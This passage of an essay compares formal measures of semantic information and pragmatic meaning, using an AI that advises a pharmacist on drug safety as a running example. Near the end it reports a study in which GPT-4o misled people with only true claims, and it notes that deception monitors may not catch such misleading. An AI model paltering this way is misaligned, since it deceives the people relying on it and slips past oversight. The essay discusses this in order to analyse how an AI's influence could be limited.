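A source with low entropy can produce messages with high Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that even when a source has only two possible messages, both messages can be arbitrarily complex.

A text's complexity, the length of its shortest program, depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. A program in one language can run in another if a translator comes with it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the text. The complexities of a text in any two general-purpose languages therefore differ by at most a constant that is the same for every text. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that this constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough texts. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected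 the complexities given by reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, which is negligible for a text as long as *War and Peace*.

A difference of hundreds of bits is far larger than the one-word answer itself, which takes up 48 bits. According to *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, which makes estimates for short strings unstable. Someone could even design a language in which the one-digit program 0 prints "unsafe" and all other programs are those of an existing language with a 1 in front. The language would still be general-purpose, and "unsafe" would have a complexity of 1 bit. Even in a fixed language, no program can compute the complexity of every text, and file compression gives only an upper limit.

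Choosing a language also amounts to choosing probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a "universal distribution" that gives each text x the probability 2^(−K(x)), so the text's surprisal equals its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). A different language produces a different distribution. The number of bits that Kolmogorov's measure assigns to the answer "unsafe" therefore still depends on a choice of probabilities, as the programmer's 48 bits did.

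An answer has a definite number of bits only relative to a stated probability distribution, and the right distribution depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to store the AI's answers in as little space as possible should use the AI's own answer frequencies, taken from a log. If the engineer instead wants to know how much "unsafe" will surprise the pharmacist, he needs her expectations, which no record of the AI's output contains.

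## What does the logical theory of meaning measure?

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) proposed measuring a sentence's information, in bits, by the possibilities it rules out. Their measure requires neither a log of the AI's answers nor the pharmacist's expectations. They applied it only to statements and left out what a sender means to convey and what a receiver gets from a message, which they thought belonged to a future theory of pragmatic information.

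### Possibilities ruled out

The theory assumes a simple formal language, with names for a fixed number of things and a fixed number of basic properties. An atomic sentence says that one thing has one property. A state description asserts or denies each atomic sentence, so it describes one complete way the world could be, as far as the language can express it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. This gives six atomic sentences and 2⁶ = 64 state descriptions. The statement "a is a young man and b is a young woman" is true in four of them, which differ only in what they say about c. It rules out the other 60, and those exclusions are its content.

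To get from content to an amount, the theory gives every state description a positive weight, with all the weights summing to 1. The logical probability m(s) of a sentence s is the total weight of the states in which s is true. No one has to observe any frequencies to find it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel required m to treat all things alike, all basic properties alike, and each property like its opposite, so every atomic sentence has a logical probability of 1/2. They then defined two measures:

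cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s) bits.

The first is the total weight of the states that s rules out. The second has the same formula as surprisal, but m(s) is the probability that s is true, not that someone sends it.

Suppose a language for the pharmacy describes a pair of drugs by three basic properties: unsafe, expensive and out of stock. These give eight possible states, each with a weight of 1/8.

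| Statement about the pair | States ruled out | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or out of stock, or both | 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| Unsafe | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Unsafe and expensive | 6 of 8 | 3/4 | 2 |
| Unsafe, expensive and out of stock | 7 of 8 | 7/8 | 3 |

### Why there are two measures

Carnap and Bar-Hillel found that no single measure could satisfy all their intuitions. One was that the information in independent statements should add up. With inf it does, since each of the three atomic sentences adds 1 bit. With cont, the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The amounts shrink because the statements overlap in what they exclude. "Unsafe" and "expensive" both rule out a safe, cheap pair, so whichever comes second has less left to exclude.

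Another intuition is that two statements together shouldn't carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. This always holds for cont, and the joint cont equals the sum if and only if the statements rule out no state in common. For example, "the pair is unsafe" rules out the four safe states, and "if the pair is unsafe, it is out of stock" rules out the two states in which it is unsafe and in stock. Their cont values are 1/2 and 1/4, and their joint cont is 3/4. Their inf values are 1 bit and 0.42 bits, but their joint inf is 2 bits, which is more than the sum.

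The excess can be much larger. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give an example in which six basic properties allow 64 possible descriptions of one thing. Each of two statements leaves 32 descriptions open and so carries 1 bit, but only one description is compatible with both, so together they carry 6 bits. A rule limiting each AI answer to an inf of 1 bit would permit both statements, although the second gives 5 bits to anyone who already has the first.

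Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two concepts of amount of information, and that cont suits one and inf the other. *The Dissolution of Bar-Hillel–Carnap Paradox by Semantic Information Theory* (Gorsky, 2018) describes cont as a measure of a statement's substance and inf as a measure of how unexpected its truth is.

### One bit for every reader

The logical theory assigns 1 bit to "the pair is unsafe" whether the listener is the pharmacist, a colleague who had already decided to withhold the drugs, or a customer who doesn't believe the AI. How often the AI gives that answer doesn't matter either. If it starts to answer "unsafe" for every pair, the surprisal of the word in the engineer's log falls to zero, but its inf is still 1 bit.

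The logical theory assigns logically equivalent sentences the same amount of information, because they rule out the same states. This is an advantage over counting bits with a language model's probabilities, which can give "unsafe" and "not safe" very different amounts. Limiting what an AI says, however it phrases it, requires a measure that doesn't depend on wording.

The single bit depends on the choice of language, because it assumes that "unsafe" is a basic property. The basic properties could instead be "harms the heart" and "harms the liver", with a pair counted as unsafe if it does either. Three of the four possible states are then unsafe, so "unsafe" carries 0.42 bits and "safe" carries 2 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that a sentence can give two people different information if they interpret it in different languages. The information can also differ if they judge the sentence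 against different evidence.

To allow for evidence, they defined a relative measure. The information that a sentence h adds to evidence e is

inf(h/e) = inf(e and h) − inf(e) = −log₂ [m(e and h)/m(e)].

The result depends on how m weights the states. The simplest choice weights them all equally, but then no number of safe pairs changes the probability that the next pair is unsafe. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this unacceptable for science, since nobody could learn from experience. Another function they considered, m*, gives more weight to states in which things resemble one another. In a language with one basic property, it yields Laplace's rule of succession: if s₁ of the s things examined so far had the property, the next one has it with probability (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2). If the pharmacist's only evidence is that 14 earlier pairs were all safe, the next pair is unsafe with probability 1/16.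 This is also her starting belief in the running example, and relative to this evidence "the pair is unsafe" carries 4 bits.

Even those 4 bits depend on what her evidence supports, which may differ from what she believes. A nervous pharmacist with the same 14 cases might think the next pair is as likely to be unsafe as safe, but the answer would still carry 4 bits.

The relative measure also doesn't depend on trust, because it is calculated as if the answer were an established fact. The pharmacist allows for false alarms, so "unsafe" raises her belief only to 15/16, which gives a specific surprise of 3.42 bits. If she trusted the AI completely, her belief would rise to 1 and the specific surprise would be 4 bits, the same as inf(h/e). If she ignored the AI, the specific surprise would be zero, but inf(h/e) would still be 4 bits.

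The theory does not account for what is at stake. In the language with three basic properties, "unsafe", "expensive" and "out of stock" each carry 1 bit because m has to treat the properties alike. Yet a mistake about "unsafe" could kill a patient, while a mistake about "out of stock" would probably just send someone to another pharmacy.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory describes an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and knows everything that follows from her evidence. They knew that real readers aren't like this, and compared their theory to the physics of ideal gases, which is useful even though no actual gas is ideal. One of their theorems shows how strong the assumption is. For someone who already knows i, learning j increases cont by as much as learning "if i, then j". If a pharmacist knows that a patient has kidney disease, she therefore gains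 as much from "if this patient has kidney disease, the pair is unsafe for him" as from "the pair is unsafe for him". A tired pharmacist might read the first sentence without remembering the patient's kidney disease, and so fail to conclude that the pair is unsafe for him.

### Contradictions

A contradiction is false in every state, so it rules out all of them. Its cont is 1, the maximum, and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". They didn't require information to be true, so they counted a false sentence that says a lot as highly informative.

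Content does not measure influence, because a contradiction has the most content in the logical theory but would not be the most influential answer an AI could give. If the AI tells the pharmacist that a pair of drugs is both safe and unsafe to combine, she can't act on both claims, so she will most likely look the pair up or ignore the answer.

Contradictions can also build up over several messages. Carnap and Bar-Hillel consider a series of 64 messages, each of which rules out one of the 64 equally weighted states in their census. The first message carries about 0.02 bits. The 63rd carries 1 bit, because it decides between the last two states. The 64th rules out the only state left and carries infinitely many bits. Similarly, if the AI calls a pair safe on Monday and unsafe on Tuesday, each answer carries 1 bit by itself but the two together carry infinitely many, even though the pharmacist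 might simply go by the more recent answer.

Philosophers call this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Luciano Floridi avoids it by counting only true content as information. Gorsky replaces classical logic, in which every sentence follows from a contradiction, with a paraconsistent logic, in which this isn't so. Each atomic sentence can be true, false or both, so k atomic sentences give 3^k possible states instead of 2^k. Some states now fit a contradictory description, so its inf is finite. With one atomic sentence, a description that picks out the "both" case has an inf of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

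Gorsky's approach is a reasonable way to represent someone who has received conflicting reports and hasn't yet decided which to reject, but it doesn't determine what she will do. The two reports contain the same number of bits whichever one she rejects, but the patient goes without his drugs only if she rejects "safe".

### Logical truths and proofs

A logical truth has the opposite problem because it is true in every state, so it rules out nothing and both its measures are zero. Carnap and Bar-Hillel apply this to mathematics too, saying that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no semantic information. A conclusion that follows from someone's evidence also carries no information relative to that evidence, since an ideal receiver would already know it.

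Real readers can learn a lot from mathematical truths, even though the logical theory assigns them zero bits. Suppose a prescription is for 17 doses of 19 mg, and the pharmacist knows that the whole course must not exceed 320 mg. She hasn't done the multiplication and is about to hand over the drugs when the AI tells her that 17 × 19 = 323, so she withholds them. An AI could have far larger effects in the same way. For instance, the prime factors of a large number may allow someone to read encrypted messages, and the statement that they are its factors is also a mathematical truth. A limit on semantic information would not block any such answer.

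*The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) traces the debate about this problem, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the "scandal of deduction". If a valid argument never adds information, he asked, what is the point of logic and mathematics? Carnap and Bar-Hillel's partial reply was that such sentences could carry a good deal of information in another sense, such as "psychological information" for a particular person. The philosopher Carl Hempel likewise thought that a theorem asserts nothing beyond its axioms but can be psychologically new to someone who hadn't noticed what they implied. This is plausible for the pharmacist, but neither reply supplies the psychological theory needed to measure the size of the effect.

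Ludwig Wittgenstein blamed the difficulty on poor notation and thought that a suitable one would let people see by inspection what follows from what. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false atomic sentences, seems to do this, but the table for 100 atomic sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that computer scientists generally believe no shortcut is fast enough for every case. In first-order logic, which can also express relations and statements about "all" or "some" things, no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. Hintikka considered measures of information that nobody can calculate "well-nigh absurd". They would also be awkward as a safety limit, because an inspector couldn't always tell whether an answer complied.

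Hintikka's own solution was to count possibilities as they appear to the reader. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka explains that some of the possibilities a sentence seems to leave open are only apparent, and that eliminating them requires logical inference. Surface information counts these apparent possibilities, while depth information leaves them out. A deduction can therefore increase surface information without changing depth information, which corresponds to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure.

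Hintikka's distinction between surface and depth information explains how a proof can inform someone, but it applies to few proofs. Surface information grows only when an argument introduces new individuals, which happens in some arguments about relations. In propositional logic, which only combines whole sentences with words such as "and", "or" and "not", surface and depth information are equal, so even a very long deduction adds no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hintikka's attempt technically heroic but ultimately unsuccessful.

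D'Agostino and Floridi kept the idea of degrees of depth but based them on the assumptions a reasoner has to make. Suppose the pharmacist knows that a patient takes one of two blood thinners, but not which, and that a new drug is dangerous with either. To conclude that the new drug is dangerous for him, she can assume that he takes the first, then assume that he takes the second, and see that it is dangerous in both cases. Her evidence contains neither assumption, and D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions "virtual information". Reasoning that needs none is uninformative in their sense. Each further level of nested assumptions makes more conclusions available but takes more computation. D'Agostino's *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats the ideal receiver as a limit that real reasoners approach as their computing resources grow, and D'Agostino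 and Larese (2023) extend the approach to first-order logic.

In the account of the philosophers Berto and Jago, limited reasoners can entertain impossible scenarios. Panahy (2023), in *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, explains that on this account a proof is informative if it rules out a scenario that a competent reasoner could have taken seriously, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A scenario is obviously impossible only if some sentence is both true and false in it. The more steps it takes to expose such a contradiction, the easier it is to miss. A one-step inference is therefore trivial, but a chain of trivial steps can lead to a nontrivial conclusion. Panahy supports the approach but objects that its definitions reflect only an argument's logical complexity, not the richness of its subject matter.

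These later accounts are much closer to real readers, and they could help explain why people need an AI's proof. But they measure how hard a conclusion is to reach, which is a poor guide to its effect. If the limit for the pharmacist's prescription had been 330 mg, the multiplication would have been just as hard, and she would have handed over the drugs anyway. If she trusts the AI, she may not do the multiplication at all, and then its difficulty doesn't affect her decision.

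## Can a false answer carry information?

Suppose the AI tells the pharmacist that a pair of drugs is safe when it is unsafe. She believes the answer completely and hands over the drugs. If "unsafe" is a basic property, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory assigns the answer 1 bit, just as it would if the answer were true. Other philosophers think the answer carries no information, because they accept the veridicality thesis, the claim that only what is true counts as semantic information.

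### Arguments for requiring truth

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that information is what can give people knowledge, and nobody can know something that isn't true. After reading the false answer "safe", the pharmacist believes that the pair is safe but doesn't know it. Dretske added that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But he claimed this only for one central sense of "information" and granted that the word has others, as *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) points out.

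*Information, veridicality, and inferential knowledge* (Fresco, McGivern and Ghose, 2017) also lists Paul Grice among those who think that information is always true. Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning only partly supports this view. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, and Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean, by convention, that the bus is full, even if the driver rings them by mistake on an empty one. The AI's "safe" also gets its meaning from a convention, so it is more like the bell than the spots.

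Floridi (2007), in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, started with a very broad definition, on which every meaningful statement counts as information, and narrowed it until the implausible results disappeared. He excluded logical truths, such as "the coin landed heads or tails", because nobody learns anything from them, and contradictions, because they would otherwise be the most informative statements of all. If all the remaining statements count, which could be either true or false, a database gains information with every new entry, even if every second entry denies the one before. Floridi concluded that inconsistency must be able to destroy information.

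Last, Floridi claimed that falsehood can also destroy information. If the only manuscript of an ancient work correctly records that a philosopher went to Rome, and a copyist writes "Alexandria" instead, the new sentence has as much content as the old one. Floridi thought that information had clearly been lost, and requiring information to be true explains the loss.

Only this last step requires information to be true, since a rule against inconsistent collections would handle the database. Scarantino and Piccinini have a good reply to this step. When people say that a text has lost information, they may mean that it contains less, that it no longer contains the same things, or that its contents are worth less as knowledge. A falsified text loses information in the last two senses, even if false statements count as information. Replacing every truth in a chemistry manuscript with an equally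 informative truth from biology would also be a serious loss, even though the new text would be true.

Floridi also argued from grammar that false information is not information. A male policeman is both male and a policeman, but a good policeman may be a bad person, so "good policeman" doesn't split into two descriptions. Floridi held that "false information" doesn't split either, because "the earth has two moons" is false but isn't information about the earth's moons. Scarantino and Piccinini object that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. They think the statement is both false and information.

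### Arguments against requiring truth

Scarantino and Piccinini count falsehoods as information mainly because scientists do. Psychologists describe the mind as processing information, including false information. One study, for example, found that older adults were more likely than young adults to believe false information. If the veridicality thesis were right, these psychologists would be wrong about what the mind processes. Computer scientists also use the word "information" for both true and false data, and for instructions, which are neither true nor false. An AI's answer can also be an instruction, such as "Don't dispense these drugs." A measure that counts only truths would leave this answer out, even though the pharmacist might well obey it.

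Scarantino and Piccinini make a separate argument about natural signs. A doorbell usually means that there is a visitor, but sometimes a child has rung it and run away. The ring still carries the information that a visitor is *probably* at the door, which is why people go and look. On this view, a signal carries information about something if it makes that thing more probable, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 99% of the pairs the AI calls safe really are safe, compared with 10% of the pairs it calls unsafe. Then even a mistaken "safe" carries the natural information that the pair is probably safe. They agree that it could carry the natural information that the pair *is* safe only if that were true. But by convention "safe" means that the pair is safe, so a mistaken "safe" carries false information in that sense.

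Another critic, James Fetzer, gave the example "There is life elsewhere in the universe", whose truth may never be known. Scarantino and Piccinini share his conclusion but reject the example, because a defender of the thesis can say the sentence is information if such life exists, whether or not anyone finds out.

Fresco, McGivern and Ghose argue that people can gain knowledge by reasoning from false information. A pharmacist who miscounts 52 tablets as 53 can still come to know that there are enough for a 30-day course. Someone who holds that information must be true might reply that her knowledge came from the true part of her belief, that there were more than 30. In a similar case from Floridi, a motorist tells a garage that his wife left the car's lights on and the battery is now flat. He left the lights on himself, but the mechanic only needs to know that the battery is flat.

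Some philosophers take a middle position and measure how close a statement is to the truth. Cevolani (2014), in *Strongly Semantic Information as Information About the Truth*, compared several ways of making the veridicality thesis precise and favoured "partial truth", the amount of information about the truth that a statement conveys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false statement "there will be 201" is more informative, by any ordinary standard, than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200". Floridi can accept this because he separates being informative from being information.

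### Floridi's measure

Carnap and Bar-Hillel measured a statement's informativeness by the possibilities it rules out. Floridi's *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004) instead bases the measure on how far the statement departs from the actual situation. Floridi calls this distance the discrepancy, ϑ, and it runs from −1 to 1.

A true statement that describes the situation exactly has a discrepancy of 0. Any other true statement is somewhat vacuous, because it would also hold in other situations. Its discrepancy is the share of possible situations in which it holds, which reaches 1 for a logical truth. A false statement has a negative discrepancy, equal in size to the share of its parts that are wrong. For contradictions, Floridi sets the discrepancy at −1. The degree of informativeness is then

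ι = 1 − ϑ².

On a graph this is a parabola, with its peak of 1 at the exact truth and zeros at both ends.

Suppose the pharmacy's language has two properties, "unsafe" and "out of stock", and the pair has both. "Unsafe and out of stock" scores 1. "Unsafe" is true in two of the four possible situations, so ϑ = 1/2 and ι = 0.75. "Safe and out of stock" gets one of its two parts wrong, so ϑ = −1/2 and ι is also 0.75. If the language had a third property and the false description got that right too, it would have one error in three and score 0.89, while "unsafe" would still score 0.75. The false description would then be more informative than the true one by Floridi's measure, although he wouldn't count it as information because it is false.

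The parabola doesn't quite fit the reasons he gave for it. He wanted ι to fall fastest with the first steps away from the truth, but a parabola is flat at its peak. In a description with six parts, the first error lowers ι by 1/36 and the last by 11/36. The quantity of information, which he calculated from the area under the curve, is closer to what he intended. By that measure, "unsafe" has only 31% of the maximum.

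Floridi scored contradictions at zero to remove the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Fresco and Michael argue in *Information and veridicality* that it seems paradoxical only under certain assumptions, including that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same thing.

### Coghill's objection and his replacement

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, accepts Floridi's aims but argues that his formulas don't achieve them. The statement "the pair is safe and unsafe" has one true part and one false part, so its share of errors is 1/2 and ι is 0.75 instead of zero. A contradiction always contains at least one true part, so counting errors can never give it the full discrepancy of −1.

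A statement that is wrong in every part does get −1, even if it could have been true. If the pair is unsafe and out of stock, "safe and in stock" scores zero, although Floridi required such ordinary falsehoods to score more than contradictions. Coghill's paper treats the contradiction as the main failure, which seems to me the wrong order of severity.

Floridi can answer the first objection with his own rule, because he introduced the error count only for statements that could have been true and fixed the value for contradictions separately. He meant the count for statements like "Safe and in stock."

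Coghill also objects that the two halves of Floridi's scale measure different things. A description with six parts, one of them wrong, has a discrepancy of −0.167. Changing a single "and" to "or" can make the description true, with a discrepancy of 0.047, so it moves from one side of zero, the value for exact truth, to the other without passing through it.

His replacement puts truth and falsehood on two axes at right angles, with the actual situation where they meet. Statements made only of true parts lie on one axis, statements made only of false parts lie on the other, and mixtures lie in between. If ϑ_T and ϑ_F are a statement's distances along the two axes, its informativeness comes from the equation of a unit sphere, the three-dimensional version of the unit circle:

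ι² = 1 − (ϑ_T² + ϑ_F²).

Coghill uses the squares as his final measure, so that informativeness, misinformation and ignorance add up to 1. With four possible situations, a true statement that holds in k + 1 of them is k/3 from the centre. "Unsafe" holds in two, so it is 1/3 from the centre and scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. A false statement is as far from the centre as its true negation.

| Statement, when the pair is unsafe and out of stock | True? | Floridi's ι | Coghill's measure |
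|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and out of stock | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Yes | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Safe and out of stock | No | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Safe | No | 0 | 0.89 |
| Safe and in stock | No | 0 | 0.56 |
| Safe and unsafe | No | 0 by rule, 0.75 by counting errors | 0 |

Contradictions now score zero without a special rule, but "safe" scores as much as "unsafe". Coghill defends the equal scores with a puzzle about two doors, one leading to a fortune and the other to death. One guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. Someone who knows which guard is which can learn the right door equally well from either, because they can reverse the liar's answer.

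The defence works only for a listener who knows how to correct the lie. If the pharmacist knew that the AI always swapped its two answers, "safe" would warn her as well as a truthful "unsafe". She doesn't know that this "safe" is wrong, so she hands over the drugs.

### Falsehood in measures of effect

A measure of effect doesn't depend on truth. Weinberger uses the same KL divergence as specific surprise, so the answer "safe" has an effect of 0.09 bits on the pharmacist whether or not the pair is safe. If she had been 15/16 sure that the pair was unsafe and then believed the AI completely, the same answer, true or false, would have had an effect of 4 bits.

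Weinberger accepts that his formula gives useful and misleading messages the same number, so he separately sorts messages into three classes. A message is useful if the receiver is better off with it than without it, irrelevant if it makes no difference to her, and disinformation if she is worse off. The pragmatic information of a whole set of messages is the sum of the amounts in the three classes. He doesn't try to measure how much better or worse off she is. He points out that bits don't measure value in dollars, and that it is unclear how to compare a message that will probably help but might lead to disaster with one whose results are always mildly bad.

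These classes don't match true and false, because a true answer can mislead. A false answer can also help. If the AI says that a pair of drugs harms the liver when it actually harms the heart, the pharmacist withholds the pair and the patient benefits.

The division also classifies each message as a whole, whatever the occasion, which is awkward for an AI with two possible answers, since "safe" helps with one pair and harms with another. To apply it, we have to treat the answer to each question as a separate message. Suppose the AI gives 50 answers of each kind, and 10 of the "unsafe" answers and 2 of the "safe" ones are wrong. The average is then 1.76 bits per answer, of which 1.41 are useful and 0.34 are disinformation. Nearly all of the disinformation comes from the false alarms. The two wrong "safe" answers are the most likely to kill someone, but they contribute only about 0.002 bits.

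Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to go on existing. To find its value, they first let the system run from its actual correlations with the environment. They then scramble those initial correlations, so that the system's starting state no longer depends on its surroundings, and let events run as before. The value is the system's viability in the first case minus its viability in the second. They measure viability by how low the entropy of the system's state is, because a system with high entropy is unlikely to stay within the few states in which it can survive.

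A bird that remembers where it hid food may starve if it is moved to a random forest, because its memories are useless there. Those memories therefore have a high value in its own forest. Moving a rock to another field makes almost no difference to whether it crumbles within a year, so any information the rock has about its field is worth very little.

The value of information can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. The bacterium would do better if it could not sense the food at all. They see this as a natural way for information to misrepresent the world.

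The amount of semantic information, in contrast, is never negative. It is the smallest amount of correlation that a partial scrambling can leave in place without changing viability. In one of their simulations, an agent in the middle of a row of five places has 2.32 bits of information about which one holds food. It can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to tell those apart, and only 1.37 bits matter to its survival. Scrambling all the information lowers its viability by about 22 bits. Semantic information includes correlations that help or harm survival, so an agent that used its knowledge to avoid food could also have a positive amount.

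We can apply the same comparison to the pharmacy by counting the dangerous pairs the pharmacist withholds instead of measuring entropy. Suppose half of the pairs are unsafe and the AI always swaps its answers, calling unsafe pairs "safe" and safe pairs "unsafe". The pharmacist believes every "safe", so she withholds none of the dangerous pairs. If the answers were shuffled among the questions, she would withhold 47% of the dangerous pairs. The AI's answers are perfectly correlated with the facts, but the correlation has a negative value because it leads her to withhold fewer dangerous pairs than she would with shuffled answers.

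This kind of value still doesn't measure influence, because it compares the AI's answers with scrambled answers rather than with no answers. If the AI answers "unsafe" for every pair, its answers have no correlation with the facts, so scrambling them changes nothing and their value is zero, even though they lead the pharmacist to withhold nearly every pair.

### Truth and limits on influence

A theory of knowledge can reasonably count only true answers as information. A pharmacist who reads "safe" about an unsafe drug pair has learned nothing about its safety, so a score of zero is appropriate.

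A limit on an AI's influence has to count false answers along with true ones. If it counted only true answers, the AI could tell any number of lies. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to know which answers were true, and people often consult an AI because they don't know. Nor should the limit subtract the harm done by some answers from the good done by others. Otherwise, an AI could use many helpful warnings to offset a false answer of "safe" that killed someone.

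## How much does an answer convey beyond its literal content?

Even an AI that never lies can mislead. Suppose the AI may now answer in its own words, and the pharmacist asks whether a patient may take two drugs together. Most patients who took both had serious bleeding, but a few did not. The AI replies, "Some patients have taken both without trouble." This is true, so it satisfies the veridicality thesis, but she will probably read it as a cautious yes.

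The literal content doesn't justify that reading. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, the sentence rules out only the states in which nobody has taken both drugs without trouble, and the drugs may be unsafe together in many of the remaining states. The reassurance is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without literally saying it.

### Grice's maxims

Grice explained implicature by treating conversation as a joint activity. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists the more specific maxims under four headings. Each maxim lets the pharmacist infer something from the AI's answer.

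| Heading | What a speaker should do | What the pharmacist may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as required, and no more | Some patients did have trouble, or the AI would have said "all" |
| Quality | Say only what they believe and have evidence for | The AI knows of such patients |
| Relation | Be relevant | Those patients' experience is a guide to this one |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | The AI had a reason not to say just "safe" |

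She asked about this patient, but the AI told her about others, which doesn't literally answer her question. She has no reason to think that the AI has stopped cooperating, and a cooperative speaker would mention the other patients only if their experience suggested that this one could take both drugs. The AI could expect her to work this out and did nothing to stop her, so she concludes that it meant "probably yes".

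The maxim of quantity supports the opposite inference, because "some" suggests "not all". Grice's theory doesn't settle how the pharmacist should weigh this warning against the reassurance, and if she is busy, she may notice only the reassurance. If the answer halves her belief that the pair is unsafe, from 1/16 to 1/32, the KL divergence is only about 0.015 bits. Most of the harm comes from what the AI left out, since the full facts would have made her almost certain that the pair was unsafe.

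Speakers can also withdraw an implicature without contradicting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a speaker who adds that he doesn't mean to imply any doubt. The AI could likewise add "but I don't mean that the pair is safe" to its answer about other patients, but it would contradict itself if it added this to the answer "the pair is safe". Speakers can therefore easily mislead people and later deny having done so.

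There is some evidence that AI systems can palter, or mislead people with true claims, on request. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o had to promote conspiracy theories using only true claims. It still found largely effective ways to mislead people. The paper points out that fact-checkers can't flag accurate claims, and that automated deception monitors may have the same difficulty. The study as a whole found substantial effects on what participants believed, but not on sharing.

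### Relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson kept Grice's idea that hearers infer what a speaker intends, but they replaced his maxims with a theory of attention. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) describes a message as more relevant to someone the greater its positive cognitive effects and the less effort it takes to process. Cognitive effects are changes in how a person represents the world. The most important kind is a conclusion that follows from the message and the person's background knowledge together, but from neither alone. For example, someone who sees a train arrive and remembers the timetable can conclude that the train is late. A message can also strengthen, revise or overturn an existing belief.

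Wilson and Sperber illustrate both factors with Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. Her host could truthfully tell her "We are serving meat", "We are serving chicken", or "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46". The second sentence is more relevant than the first because it implies everything the first does and more. It is more relevant than the third because it takes less effort to understand. Since 7² − 3 is 46, the second and third sentences are true in the same states, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory assigns them the same number of bits.

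Cognitive effects also differ from surprisal because they include every conclusion that a message leads the reader to draw. If the pharmacist remembers giving the same pair of drugs to someone last week, she also learns from "unsafe" that a second patient is in danger, although the word is no more surprising. Wilson and Sperber count a change as a positive effect only if it is worthwhile, such as a true conclusion. That definition is too narrow for a limit on influence.

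Relevance is hard to use as a measure mainly because neither effects nor effort has an agreed unit. Wilson and Sperber concede that researchers can probably count some aspects, such as processing time and the number of conclusions, but not others, such as the strength of a conclusion or the level of attention. They therefore treat relevance as comparative. People can judge that "chicken" is more relevant than "meat", but the theory doesn't always rank two messages when one has greater effects but takes more effort. A comparative account may well be realistic psychology, but an inspector could not use it to check whether an answer exceeds a limit.

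Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, also think that direct estimates of effects and effort would rest on assumptions about the mind that are probably wrong. They instead propose the KL divergence between the hearer's probabilities before and after an utterance, taken over everything the speaker communicated. In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee at 6 pm and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at that time of day. He concludes with some confidence that she doesn't want coffee, and with less confidence that she doesn't want cola or tea. The weaker conclusions matter because they may affect what he offers her next.

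Unger and Buschmeier's measure covers all of these conclusions, but it doesn't capture effort. When two interpretations have the same divergence, they compare the number of facts each requires in their computer program. They also write the candidate interpretations by hand and decide how easily each one is assumed to come to mind, so the results depend partly on their choices.

### The Rational Speech Act model

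The Rational Speech Act model, or RSA, turns Gricean reasoning into a calculation. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its basic form, which has three parts. A literal listener hears an utterance u and keeps only the states s in which it is true:

L₀(s|u) ∝ P(s) if u is true in s, and 0 otherwise.

A speaker who knows the state prefers utterances that would lead this listener to it:

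S₁(u|s) ∝ exp(α [ln L₀(s|u) − C(u)]).

Here C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length, and α is the speaker's rationality. The higher α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. Finally, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the utterance to the states in which the speaker would have chosen it:

L₁(s|u) ∝ P(s) S₁(u|s).

Suppose the pharmacist asks how many patients in a small study had side effects. The AI can answer "none", "some" or "all". The three states are equally likely, α is 1 and no answer has a cost. If all the patients had side effects, the literal listener would assign the true state a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 1/2 after hearing "some", so the speaker says "all" twice as often as "some". If only some of the patients had side effects, "some" is the only true answer.

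| On hearing "some" | None | Some but not all | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Literal listener | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the speaker says "some" in this state | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
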